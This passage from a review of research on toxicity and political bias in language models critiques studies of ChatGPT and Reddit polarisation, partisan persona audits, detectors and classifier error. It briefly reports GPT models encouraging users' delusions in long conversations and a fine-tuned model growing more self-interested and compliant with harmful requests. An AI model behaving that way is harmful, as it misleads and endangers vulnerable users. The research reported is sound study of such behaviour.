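More seriously, the table also shows that phrasing hardly changed in the winter when ChatGPT appeared. Nearly all of the estimated effect comes from the previous winter, when both groups moved towards the centre. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they found a deviation from the earlier pattern rather than an absolute move apart.

The movement in 2021 may well be a product of how the commenters were sorted. Someone who rarely used partisan phrases but happened to write "gun violence" in two comments in October 2021 would be classed as liberal-leaning, and those same comments would make the liberal group look more liberal in the months before 30 November 2021. In December that person would return to their usual wording and the group's average would drift towards the centre, an effect known as regression to the mean. This would not happen in 2022, because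 comments from that year were not used in the sorting. Subtracting one winter's change from the other's would then produce apparent polarisation even if ChatGPT had no effect.

To rule out other causes, Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis with false release dates. These are the effects they found:

| Date tested | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Actual release | −0.0030 | +0.0026 |
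| One year earlier | +0.0033 | −0.0030 |
| Six months earlier | +0.0036 | −0.0020 |
| Midterm election, 8 November 2022 | −0.0009 | −0.0004 |

They argue that these results exclude both an existing trend towards polarisation and an effect of the election, since none of the false dates shows the two sides moving apart. That is a fair answer to those two objections, but the method also finds effects of about the same size on dates when nothing was released, which is not very reassuring. Regression to the mean would produce this pattern. Moving the date back a year puts the drift of winter 2021–22 in the supposed ChatGPT year, which reverses the signs. Moving it back six months puts the comparison year's cut-off just before the sorting period began, so the groups seem to move apart in that year, which also reverses the signs. The election test compares only weeks before December, when no drift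 is expected, and finds little effect.

The effect was also about four times as large among less active authors, which Wang and colleagues attribute to heavier use of ChatGPT. But these authors are also the most likely to be misclassified because of a few chance phrases. Sorting all authors by their comments from before September 2021 would remove the overlap and show how much of the effect remains. Until someone does this, the study is weak evidence that ChatGPT made political wording more partisan.

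### Detecting a model's help

Wang and colleagues propose that ChatGPT polarised the forum because replies written with its help echo the posts they answer. Most replies go to people on the same side, so the echo would reinforce partisanship more often than moderate it. Testing this requires knowing which comments were written with a model's help, and Reddit doesn't record that.

Wang and colleagues relied on indirect signs that a comment was written with a chatbot's help. Such comments tend to be longer and to contain more passive verbs. They are also more predictable, which the researchers measured with GPT-2, a model from 2019. Their main measure was a detector that OpenAI released the same year to identify GPT-2's output. It estimates the probability that a person wrote a text, and the researchers classed the 30 per cent of comments with the lowest estimates as "assisted".

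That cut-off would label 30 per cent of comments as assisted even if nobody had used ChatGPT. The detector's estimates are also implausibly high. More than a quarter of the comments scored 0.52 or higher, and the median was 0.165, although three of the four three-month periods in the data came before ChatGPT existed.

In the paper's own example, a Reddit user introduced a comment as "ChatGPT's take", and the detector gave it a score of 0.13. A quarter of all comments scored 0.009 or less. If scores were spread evenly between 0.009 and the median, the 30 per cent cut-off would be about 0.04, and the only comment known to come from ChatGPT would count as human.

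Wang and colleagues reply that they are interested in averages, and that random errors cancel out over millions of comments. They also got similar results when they classed the lowest 10 or 50 per cent as assisted, and they argue that early ChatGPT text was easier to recognise than later models' text. But if the detector tends to class long, formal comments by people as assisted, its errors aren't random and more data won't correct them.

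Such errors could even create the echo. A long reply to a post about voter ID laws is likely to repeat the phrase "voter ID laws", which counts as Republican even if the reply opposes them. The "assisted" comments were longer on average, so they had more room to repeat the post's vocabulary. Looking for the echo in replies from 2021, before ChatGPT was released, would help test this.

The evidence that less active authors adopted ChatGPT has a similar weakness. Their comments became about three words longer relative to the year before, but almost all of the difference comes from the comparison year. In the winter of 2022–23, the average length changed by less than a fifth of a word, and the detector's scores moved slightly towards human. How authors were sorted may explain this too, because an author needed at least one listed phrase to count as partisan, and long comments are more likely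 to contain one.

### The fall in toxicity

The toxicity result is sounder in one respect, because toxicity fell in the winter after ChatGPT's release and the researchers did not use it to sort the authors. However, the fall is significant only at the lenient 10 per cent level. A second analysis, which averaged each author's comments by day, found a larger and clearer fall (0.0033 for both groups). The separate hostility score also fell by about 0.004, from a mean of 0.504.

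Toxicity and hostility also fell in comments that the detector classed as human, so ChatGPT may not be the cause of the decline. Wang and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's polite comments improved the forum's tone and that people adapted to it. They point out that hostility fell by almost the same amount whether conservatives were answering other conservatives (0.0058) or liberals (0.0055).

This could be true, but a general drop in hostility across the forum would produce the same result. The midterm campaign ended three weeks before ChatGPT's release, and the comparison year had no midterms, so people may have been angrier in the autumn of 2022 than in the following winter. The tests with false dates cover only political slant, so they don't rule out this explanation for toxicity. The detector is also poor, so the "human" comments may include many written with ChatGPT's help.

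The study covers only three months after the release, and Wang and colleagues accept that early users may have been unusual. The sample also excludes accounts that first commented after 2021, so it would not capture a large influx of new automated accounts.

A forum's average toxicity, even if measured perfectly, would reveal little about toxic text from models. If comments from ChatGPT had a mean toxicity of 0.02, replacing 1.3 per cent of ordinary comments with them would lower the average by 0.002. If a model wrote one comment in every thousand and each scored 0.9, the average would rise by about 0.0007, which is less than the study's margin of error, so the abuse could go unnoticed.

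## Differences found between model families

To compare model families directly, researchers give several models the same task and score the output with the same tool. Few of these comparisons measure toxicity in political text. In Nudo and colleagues' comparison on X, only Google's models produced toxic replies at a higher rate than people did. The study of nine open-weight models used toxicity mainly to distinguish models' replies from people's. Other comparisons cover related properties, such as even-handedness or left–right position, and a model can do well on one of these and badly on another.

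### Partisan models on four measures

In *A Multi-Dimensional Audit of Politically Aligned Large Language Models*, Korver, Mostagir and Reda (2026) tested seven models by instructing them to act as a left-wing or right-wing person. They also tested versions of Llama 3 and Mistral fine-tuned on text based on posts from Truth Social, a right-leaning platform, or from left-leaning parts of Reddit. They measured how well each model adopted the assigned politics, how fairly it treated opponents, how truthful it was and how persuasive it was.

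The fairness measure has two parts. In the first, the models completed sentences about famous politicians, and three judge models (GPT-4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4) scored the completions for toxicity from 0 to 10. In the second, the models completed descriptions of ordinary people, such as a 26-year-old marketing associate in Miami who is "liberal" in one prompt and "conservative" in the other. A classifier labelled each completion positive, neutral or negative. Each group's score is 10 times the difference between its share of positive completions and its share of negative ones (positive minus negative).

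The table shows how much worse each model treated the other side than its own. A negative figure means the model treated its own side worse.

| Model | Toxicity gap, left-wing | Toxicity gap, right-wing | Sentiment gap, left-wing | Sentiment gap, right-wing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.97 | 0.13 | 3.25 | 2.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.39 | −0.17 | 2.50 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.04 | 0.43 | 1.62 | 1.50 |
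| Phi-4 14B | 0.59 | 0.00 | 1.12 | 0.00 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 4.27 | 2.07 | 2.00 | 3.25 |
| Grok 2 | 1.72 | 0.65 | 2.50 | 1.37 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | 0.93 | 3.25 | 3.38 |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 0.73 | 0.37 | 1.25 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 2.41 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Without an assigned side, no model had a toxicity gap above 0.14, so the differences between families appeared only once the models became partisan.

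Korver and colleagues conclude that larger models were more hostile to opponents. The right-wing results fit this conclusion, because the three largest models have the three largest toxicity gaps. The left-wing results fit it much less well. Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, had almost as large a gap as Gemma 3 and more than twice the gap of the far larger Grok 2 or GPT-4.1. Models from different developers also differ in training, so comparing seven of them can't isolate the effect of size.

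The models rank differently on hostility to politicians and on bias against ordinary conservatives. Left-wing Mistral was fairly mild about conservative politicians but had the joint largest sentiment gap between descriptions of ordinary liberals and conservatives, a bias that a study testing only insults to politicians would have missed. Its gap of 3.25 is what would result if a third of the people described went from neutral to positive when the prompt called them liberal. Left-wing Llama 3 was harsh about politicians but comparatively fair to ordinary conservatives.

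A model that insulted both sides equally would have a toxicity gap of zero, so the gap does not measure how toxic a model is overall. The judges' definition of toxicity included "constant criticism", so a sentence could score highly without containing an insult. On 100 responses that people had rated, the judges' toxicity scores correlated only moderately with the human ratings (0.51), and Detoxify's scores showed almost no correlation (−0.001). This suggests that Detoxify is poorly suited to comparing partisan models, although part of the failure may come from the definition, which is much broader than the rudeness Detoxify was trained to recognise.

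Fine-tuned models were generally fairer than role-playing ones, although right-wing Mistral's toxicity gap was larger after fine-tuning. There are only two pairs to compare. Fine-tuning also reduced right-wing Mistral's accuracy on a set of logic questions from 51 to 27 per cent. The questions have four possible answers, so it did hardly better than guessing. Among the role-playing models, the right-wing versions were less accurate on politically sensitive factual questions.

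In a test of persuasiveness, 192 Americans reported their opinions on abortion, health care and a carbon tax before and after reading arguments about them. Models with higher toxicity scores tended to change opinions more (a correlation of 0.64). The toxicity scores came from the sentences about politicians, not from the arguments that people read, so this correlation doesn't show that insults persuade people.

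Korver and colleagues also report that toxicity was unrelated to how far left or right a model had moved, but their calculation can't really support this. They appear to have correlated toxicity with a position score that is negative on the left and positive on the right. If both extremes were equally toxic and moderate models were polite, the correlation would still be about zero.

The paper concludes overall that every model was deficient on at least one of the four measures. It sets no pass mark, so this is a judgement about trade-offs rather than a test that all the models failed. The identity of one model is also uncertain, because the paper calls it GPT-4 in a table and GPT-4.1 in the charts.

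### Base models, tuned models and the words that provoke them

Differences within a family can be larger than differences between families. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu, 2026) tested seven open models on toxic and harmless prompts from the safety benchmark DecodingTrust and scored the output with Perspective. The prompts were general, and few were political.

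| Model | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 98.4% | 20.9% |
| BLOOM 7B | 95.6% | 10.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.8% | 20.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 62.8% | 2.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 99.5% | 21.7% |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 79.3% | 4.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 87.0% | 5.9% |

The base versions of Gemma, Llama and Mistral are almost indistinguishable. Instruction tuning lowered the figure for toxic prompts by 36 percentage points in Llama and 20 in Mistral. Tuning therefore created most of the difference between Llama and Mistral.

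It is unclear what the percentages measure. Zhang and colleagues describe them as average toxicity scores, but Gemma's 98 per cent on toxic prompts is higher than its maximum score of 0.84, which is impossible for an average. The percentages are more likely to be the share of prompts that produced at least one toxic output. On harmless prompts, tuned Llama had a lower percentage than tuned Mistral but a higher maximum score, 0.22 against 0.19.

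To find out which words provoked toxic output, the researchers examined the cases where the output scored at least 0.8. They used integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each token contributed to the result, to split the tokens into high-influence and low-influence groups. Nouns made up 25 per cent of the high-influence words in the prompts, ahead of verbs at 14 per cent. Some of the nouns were vulgar and others named minorities. A third of the influential words were grammatical "roots", the main word of a sentence and usually a verb. The researchers conclude that short, forceful sentences, especially commands, make toxic output more likely.

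The finding about nouns is weak because nouns are common in any English text. To show that nouns provoke toxicity, the researchers would have to compare their share among influential words with their share in all the prompts, or in prompts that led to harmless output. The finding about commands has a further problem, because a sentence has only one root. If a third of the words are roots, the average sentence is three words long, but the prompts were longer. The software probably analysed extracted fragments, and the word in a one-word fragment is automatically its root.

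In the study, insults in the prompt tended to lead to insults in the output, and profanity to profanity. One prompt swore at Donald Trump, and the continuation added another obscene insult. This suggests that an angry post from a voter is a riskier prompt than a neutral question about the same politician, whichever family the model comes from. The study doesn't report trigger words separately for each model, so it can't show whether different families react to different words.

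*PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024) is a much larger comparison, covering more than 60 models and 425,000 prompts in 17 languages. Toxicity tended to be higher in languages with less training data and in larger models. Instruction tuning and preference tuning both reduced it, but the choice of preference-tuning method made no significant difference. Perspective's scoring varies by language, which may explain some of the gap between languages. Because the models are now old and the prompts were web text, the results are best read as historical evidence about language, model size and tuning, not as a ranking of models for political writing.

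### Models that choose posts

*Polarization by Default* (Pagan, Barrie and colleagues, 2026) compared three providers' models on a different task. GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each received 100 real posts at a time from X, Bluesky or Reddit and chose ten. The instruction came in six versions. One was "Rank these posts", and others asked for posts that were engaging, informative, popular or likely to start a debate. The study ran 100 rounds for every combination of model, platform and instruction, which made 5,400 rounds and 540,000 posts shown in total.

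The researchers subtracted the average score of all posts from the average score of the chosen ones. They measured toxicity with Detoxify. Both scales run from 0 to 1.

| | Polarisation, average | Toxicity, average | Toxicity, "engaging" | Toxicity, "informative" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +0.127 | −0.014 | +0.138 | −0.103 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +0.134 | +0.017 | +0.120 | −0.101 |
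| GPT-4o mini | +0.134 | +0.002 | +0.028 | −0.055 |

All three models preferred polarised posts by about the same amount. Averaged over the six instructions, toxicity fell slightly with Claude, rose slightly with Gemini and hardly changed with GPT-4o mini. These averages differ by at most 0.031, while switching the instruction from "informative" to "engaging" changed Claude's toxicity by 0.241, so Claude's average might not have fallen with a different set of instructions.

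The polarisation result may partly reflect the posts' subject matter. Posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit had average polarisation scores of 0.45, 0.80 and 0.82 respectively, and 45, 78 and 82 per cent of them were about news and social concerns. When the models chose posts from X that would start a debate, the polarisation score rose by 0.41 and the share of news posts by 42 percentage points. The researchers used the same classifier for both measurements. The score therefore seems to track whether a post is about public affairs at least as much as whether it is divisive. Models that preferred a calm budget report to a holiday diary could thus appear to favour polarisation.

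The models also favoured left-leaning authors, who made up 18 per cent of authors in the available X posts and about 27 per cent in the posts the models chose. Claude was the most likely to leave out right-leaning authors. The researchers could classify the politics of fewer than two thirds of the 279 authors, so a few prolific users might strongly affect these results.

These results show which posts the models chose and are not evidence about how the models write. The models output only lists of numbers such as "5, 12, 3", and people had written every insult in the chosen posts. A model asked for engaging posts may choose an abusive one because it correctly predicts that people will react to it. The same model could reply to that post politely. Pagan and colleagues make the same distinction and point out that a model can moderate its own opinions while amplifying divisive posts by others.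 Conversely, a model that avoids choosing toxic posts might still write them when given a partisan persona.

### Even-handedness and political position

In November 2025, Anthropic published a comparison of six models' political even-handedness. It used 1,350 pairs of opposing requests on 150 topics. A pair might ask for one persuasive essay supporting the Democrats' health policy and another supporting the Republicans'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two replies were equally detailed, helpful and well supported. It also recorded how often a reply acknowledged the opposing view and how often a model refused.

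| Model | Even-handed | Acknowledged opposing view | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | – | – |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | Near 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | – | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

The top four models are too close to rank, as Anthropic acknowledges. It also warns that it tested the Claude, Grok and Llama models with their developers' system prompts but GPT-5 and Gemini with none, and it has found that a system prompt can appreciably change even-handedness. Anthropic used its own model as the judge. In a check, GPT-5 agreed with that model on 92 per cent of the even-handedness grades and differed from it most over Llama 4. Eleven days after publication, Anthropic corrected Sonnet 4.5's figure for opposing views from 28 to 35 per cent.

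Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports scores for two newer Claude models, 95 per cent for Opus 4.7 and 96 per cent for Sonnet 4.6. The update includes no rival models, so it doesn't show whether they have improved.

A model can be even-handed without being polite. Two equally vicious essays, one against each party, could receive a perfect score on the test. A warm essay for one party and a curt one for the other would count as bias, even if neither contained an insult.

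The Washington Post's June 2026 comparison measured which side's arguments six models presented (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). The models answered political questions in no more than 30 words, and a reporter marked each answer as containing a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* lists the model versions, and Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* gives the full breakdown.

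| Model | Left only | Right only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Gab's Arya | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 0% | 93% |

The percentages are consistent with a set of 30 questions, which would make the difference between Claude and Grok in the first column a single answer. Mediaite calls Grok and Gemini the most balanced. Gemini usually gave both sides, while Grok mostly picked one, choosing the left on some questions and the right on others. Grok gave both sides less than half as often as Claude did.

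The 30-word limit probably made answers more one-sided by leaving little room for a second argument. An Anthropic spokesperson objected that Claude normally has more space for context, and OpenAI said it could not reproduce the results. But every model had the same limit, and Gemini's answers still included both sides. The Post also asked each question five times and found the results fairly stable.

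Other tests of political position agree only in part with the Post's. A study by Forum AI, reported in The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The biased answers from the first three leaned left, while Grok's leaned mainly right. Forum AI counted the direction only of answers it had judged biased, whereas the Post counted the arguments in every answer, so the two results do not directly contradict each other. In the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026), models from several families took positions on statements from Danish candidate tests and came out in the centre or left of it.

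### The comparisons side by side

The table lists the main comparisons by date. Only the studies by Nudo and colleagues and by Korver and colleagues scored toxicity in political text that the models wrote themselves.

| Study | Models | Task | Instrument | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PolygloToxicityPrompts*, 2024 | More than 60 | Continue web text in 17 languages | Perspective | More toxicity in larger models and in languages with less data |
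| Nudo and colleagues, 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma 3, two Mistral, two DeepSeek | Reply as real users of X | Perspective, threshold 0.6 | Only Google's models exceeded the human rate of about 5% |
| Anthropic, November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, GPT-5, Llama 4 | Answer paired partisan requests | Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | Even-handedness from 66% (Llama 4) to 97% (Gemini) |
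| Zhang and colleagues, January 2026 | Gemma, BLOOM, Llama 3.1, Mistral, Mixtral | Continue general prompts | Perspective | On toxic prompts, 96–99% for 7–8B base models, 63–79% for tuned ones |
| Korver and colleagues, April 2026 | Llama 3, Mistral, Qwen 2.5, Phi-4, Gemma 3, Grok 2, GPT-4.1 | Describe politicians as a partisan | Three judge models | Left-wing toxicity gap from 0.39 (Qwen) to 4.27 (Gemma) |
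| Pagan and colleagues, April 2026 | GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash | Choose 10 of 100 posts | Detoxify and a topic-trained classifier | Polarisation +0.13 for all; toxicity −0.014 to +0.017 |
| Forum AI, May 2026 | ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok | Answer news questions | Ratings of accuracy, bias and sources | Biased answers leaned left, except Grok's |
| Schaul, June 2026 | GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Arya, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Answer in 30 words | Hand coding | Left-only answers from 7% (Gemini) to 80% (GPT-5.5) |

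The most consistent pattern across model families is that tuning reduces toxicity. It appears in *PolygloToxicityPrompts*, in the results of Zhang and colleagues, and in earlier tests by Hawkins and colleagues. Instructions can also matter more than who developed the model. Gemma 3 went from no toxicity gap to the largest one when given a left-wing role, and Claude went from avoiding toxic posts to preferring them when the goal was engagement.

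The effect of model size is less clear. Larger models were more toxic in *PolygloToxicityPrompts* and very slightly more hostile in the sentence tests by Hu and colleagues, but the left-wing results for Llama 3 don't follow this pattern.

Gemma 3 is the only model that stands out for toxicity in two studies of political text. It exceeded the human toxicity rate when it imitated users of X, and it had the largest toxicity gap when it played a partisan of either side. The agreement is more convincing because the studies used different prompts and instruments. However, it covers only one version of Gemma under partisan instructions, and the instruction-tuned Gemma models tested by Hawkins and colleagues were among the least toxic before further fine-tuning.

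Gemini scored high for balance in both Anthropic's test and the Post's. Those scores come from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro, while the excess toxicity on X came from 2.0 Flash, so the balance scores neither confirm nor contradict the toxicity finding.

Several findings have appeared only once. For example, Claude slightly avoided toxic posts, Llama 3 was hostile as a left-wing partisan, and every model that Korver and colleagues tested had a larger toxicity gap in its left-wing version than in its right-wing version. In the 2023 test by Deshpande and colleagues, personas of Democratic and Republican politicians were about equally toxic.

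No public comparison of toxicity in political writing appears to include GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2, the leading models of late 2026. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) covers six recent models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Meta's Muse Spark, but its questions were mainly about when, where and how to vote, which are unlikely to elicit insults. No version of Claude or Muse seems to have a public toxicity result for political writing. The newest DeepSeek model with one is V3, although the Post has already tested the political positions of V4 Pro.

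## How to interpret a comparison between models

A table of toxicity scores rarely shows that one model family is more toxic than another. The scores come from particular versions, settings and prompts, and any of these factors, called confounds, can create a gap that has little to do with the developer.

A developer can rank first or last depending on which of its models is tested. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six small models on 1,497 general-knowledge exam questions. The best and the worst were both Mistral 7B models. The first base version answered 29.1 per cent correctly and its instruction-tuned version 23.8 per cent, with models from two other developers in between.

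### Size, tuning and release date

Which model family does better can depend on the size of the models compared. Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Side Are You On?*, asked models for their stance on politicians' posts using five differently worded multiple-choice questions, and measured how often the answers agreed. Among the smaller models, Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters) scored 64 per cent and Llama (3 billion) scored 37 per cent. Llama was ahead among the larger ones, with 62 per cent for the 8-billion-parameter version against 50 per cent for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma.

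Tuning also affects how models compare. Osman and colleagues found that instruction tuning raised the share of neutral answers from 3 to 22 per cent in Gemma and from 0 to 11 per cent in Llama. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that tuning created most of the toxicity gap between Llama and Mistral.

A comparison between two developers' models may not hold for later releases, because developers change their methods. Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, gave 16 models personas and asked them to rate how offensive various texts were. Llama refused more often than Gemma among the older models (87 per cent of the time for Llama 2 13B, 0.2 per cent for the first-generation Gemma 7B) but less often among the newer ones (0.1 per cent for Llama 3.2 3B, 13 per cent for the second-generation Gemma 9B).

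### Silent changes

A model can change while its name stays the same. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) held long conversations with ChatGPT about conspiracy theories and delusions. They tested GPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name in OpenAI's API, which lets other software send requests to a model. Between the two tests, the balance reversed between helpful replies and harmful ones, such as those that encouraged a delusion.

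The measuring tool can change too, as it did when a newer version of Perspective changed the order of models in the HELM ranking. One precaution is to collect two samples from the same unchanged model and compare them as if they came from different models, which Kaplan (2026) calls a null test in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. If the two samples differ by 2 percentage points, a 2-point gap between two models is little evidence of a real difference.

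### System prompts and sampling settings

Most researchers test models through an API, but most people use a chat website or app, where the operator adds a system prompt and sometimes filters. Kirgis and colleagues found about three times as much harmful behaviour in GPT-4o as in GPT-5 when they used the chat interface, but at least five times as much when they used the API. GPT-4o showed almost twice as much harmful behaviour in the API as in the chat interface, while GPT-5 showed slightly less. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the system prompt, because the two interfaces may differ in other ways.

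A comparison is also unfair if only some of the models have their usual system prompts, as in Anthropic's test of even-handedness.

Many researchers set the temperature to zero to get stable results, but this can hide insults that a model produces only occasionally. A temperature of zero doesn't guarantee stability either. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites research in which accuracy at temperature zero varied between runs with a standard deviation of up to nine percentage points. It makes more sense to test at the temperature the real service uses and collect more replies.

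Some newer models also have a setting that controls whether they reason before answering. Kaplan fine-tuned a small Qwen model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model behaved no worse than one trained only on correct advice until more than three quarters of the training examples were harmful. With reasoning off, its behaviour worsened steadily as the harmful share grew. Kaplan measured self-interest and compliance with harmful requests, not rudeness, but a toxicity study should report the setting because it could also affect those results.

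### Output length and language

Longer replies have more sentences that could contain an insult. If every sentence has an independent 1 per cent chance of containing one, a three-sentence reply has a 3 per cent chance and a twenty-sentence reply 18 per cent. A model that writes longer replies can therefore have a higher rate per reply without having a higher rate per sentence. Perspective's 501-character limit can hide this difference. Instructing models to keep replies short helps only if the replies are actually short. Researchers can report the rate per 100 sentences as well as per reply.

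Language affects both the classifier and the model. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, questioned nine models about 24 political issues. In disputes between countries with different languages, the models tended to favour the side whose language the researchers used. Changing the language altered the models' positions more than adding arguments or rephrasing the question did. A researcher who tests one model in Turkish and another in Greek could therefore mistake an effect of language for a difference between developers.

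Alali and colleagues report that Mistral 7B changed sides on 19 of the 24 issues and Grok 3 mini on only five. They used a temperature of 0.9, so some of these changes may have happened by chance, and a null test would have shown how many.

### Refusals

A model that refuses a request writes nothing toxic, and it tends to refuse the requests most likely to produce abusive text. Many researchers discard refusals before scoring, which removes the hardest requests from the average of a model that refuses them but keeps them in the average of a model that answers them.

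Suppose two models receive the same 1,000 prompts, of which 800 are mild and 200 provocative. For both models, 1 per cent of replies to mild prompts and 20 per cent of replies to provocative prompts are toxic. Model A answers every prompt, but Model B refuses 150 of the provocative ones.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 1,000 | 850 |
| Toxic replies | 48 | 18 |
| Toxic share of replies | 4.8% | 2.1% |
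| Toxic share of all prompts | 4.8% | 1.8% |
| Toxic share on the 850 prompts that both answered | 2.1% | 2.1% |

Which row to use depends on the purpose. For a service that wants to expose its users to as few insults as possible, B's refusals are an advantage, and the share of all prompts is the relevant figure. The last row is better for studying how the models write, and it shows no difference between them. However, it leaves out three quarters of the provocative prompts, so it can't show how B would have answered those.

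Real refusals can be just as lopsided. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) asked small versions of Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Mistral about Americans and North Koreans with various mental health conditions. All 154 confirmed refusals came from Llama, which refused 53 per cent of one set of prompts and 76 per cent of the other. In the first set, it refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. An average of Llama's remaining answers would therefore cover a very different mix of prompts from the other models' averages.

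Kashif and colleagues then scored the refusals instead of discarding them, but this didn't solve the problem. The toxicity classifier toxic-bert flagged none of them, while HurtLex, a dictionary of hateful words, flagged them all because the software split "can't" into "can" and "t", and "can" is in the dictionary.

Refusals were difficult to detect. An early version of the filter searched for "can't" with a straight apostrophe and missed 20 refusals that used a curly one, all of them about North Koreans. Without those 20, Llama would have appeared to refuse North Korean prompts in the second set 1.15 times as often as American ones, when the true figure was 1.76.

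Different models also refuse different prompts. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4o had high refusal rates for requests about Chinese people and Iranians, while a large Llama model had high refusal rates for requests about Ethiopians and Congolese people. Personas can also change how often a model refuses. In *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* (2025), they made Qwen refuse less often, but their effects on the other three models included increases and mixed results. A researcher who compares models in partisan roles may therefore be missing responses to different prompts from each model.

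Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting the refusal rate for each group beside the scores for the answers. They also suggest a separate category for replies that begin with a disclaimer, such as "As an AI, I have no feelings", and then give an answer.

### Classifier errors

A classifier's mistakes can shrink, hide or reverse a difference between models. Let *θ* be the true share of toxic replies, *r* the share of toxic replies that the classifier catches, and *f* the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. The apparent toxicity rate is

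*p* = *rθ* + *f*(1 − *θ*)

Suppose a classifier detects 60 per cent of toxic replies and wrongly flags 3 per cent of non-toxic replies. The true rate of toxic replies is 2 per cent for Model A and 4 per cent for Model B. The last column assumes that B's insults are more sarcastic, so the classifier detects only 30 per cent of them. The counts are per 10,000 replies.

| | Model A | Model B | Model B, if more sarcastic |
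|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic replies | 200 | 400 | 400 |
| Toxic replies flagged | 120 | 240 | 120 |
| Harmless replies flagged | 294 | 288 | 288 |
| Apparent rate | 4.1% | 5.3% | 4.1% |

Model B is twice as toxic as model A, but it appears only about 1.3 times as toxic when the classifier has the same error rates on both. If B's insults are more sarcastic and the classifier misses more of them, the measured difference disappears, with 408 replies flagged for B and 414 for A.

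The assumption about sarcasm is realistic. *Harmless to You, Hurtful to Me!* (2025) studies language that young people find toxic. The texts that detectors missed in that study were mostly short and implicit, and some were sarcastic.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) explains that when toxicity is rare, false alarms cause most of the error in the measured rate. More than two thirds of Model A's flagged replies are harmless. With the error rates in the first two columns, the classifier overstates any true rate below about 7 per cent and understates any rate above it.

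A good overall score for the classifier doesn't rule out these distortions. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) asked six models about films, cities and scientists that don't exist, then pressed them in different ways to stand by their answers. An automatic scorer that looked for invented facts had an F1 of 0.916 overall, but its false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6 to 33.3 per cent across types of prompt. Those rates come from small samples, so some of the spread may be chance. A larger check on 300 matched cases is more convincing. By the scorer's count, one kind of pressure increased invented claims by 9.3 percentage points over a neutral follow-up, but by a separate rater's count the increase was only 2.3 points. The rater was a language model, so its figure isn't certain either.

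Researchers can correct for classifier errors by solving the formula for the true rate:

*θ* = (*p* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) calls this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a method from epidemiology. The estimator needs accurate error rates, and estimating a false-alarm rate of 3 per cent to within half a point takes about 4,500 harmless replies that people have labelled. Even then, the corrected rate for Model A could be from 1.1 to 2.9 per cent.

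The correction also needs separate error rates for each model. If a researcher applied Model A's error rates to the sarcastic Model B, the corrected rate for B would be 1.9 per cent instead of 4 per cent, and B would still look slightly better than A.

Errors by judge models have reversed the ranking of two real models, though on biology questions rather than toxicity. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), two judge models marked answers from Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher, but the judges put it about 12 points behind because they were much worse at marking its answers. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates made the result worse, putting Gemma 22 or 33 points behind, depending on the judge. A method that used human labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead.

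### Prompts, samples and intervals

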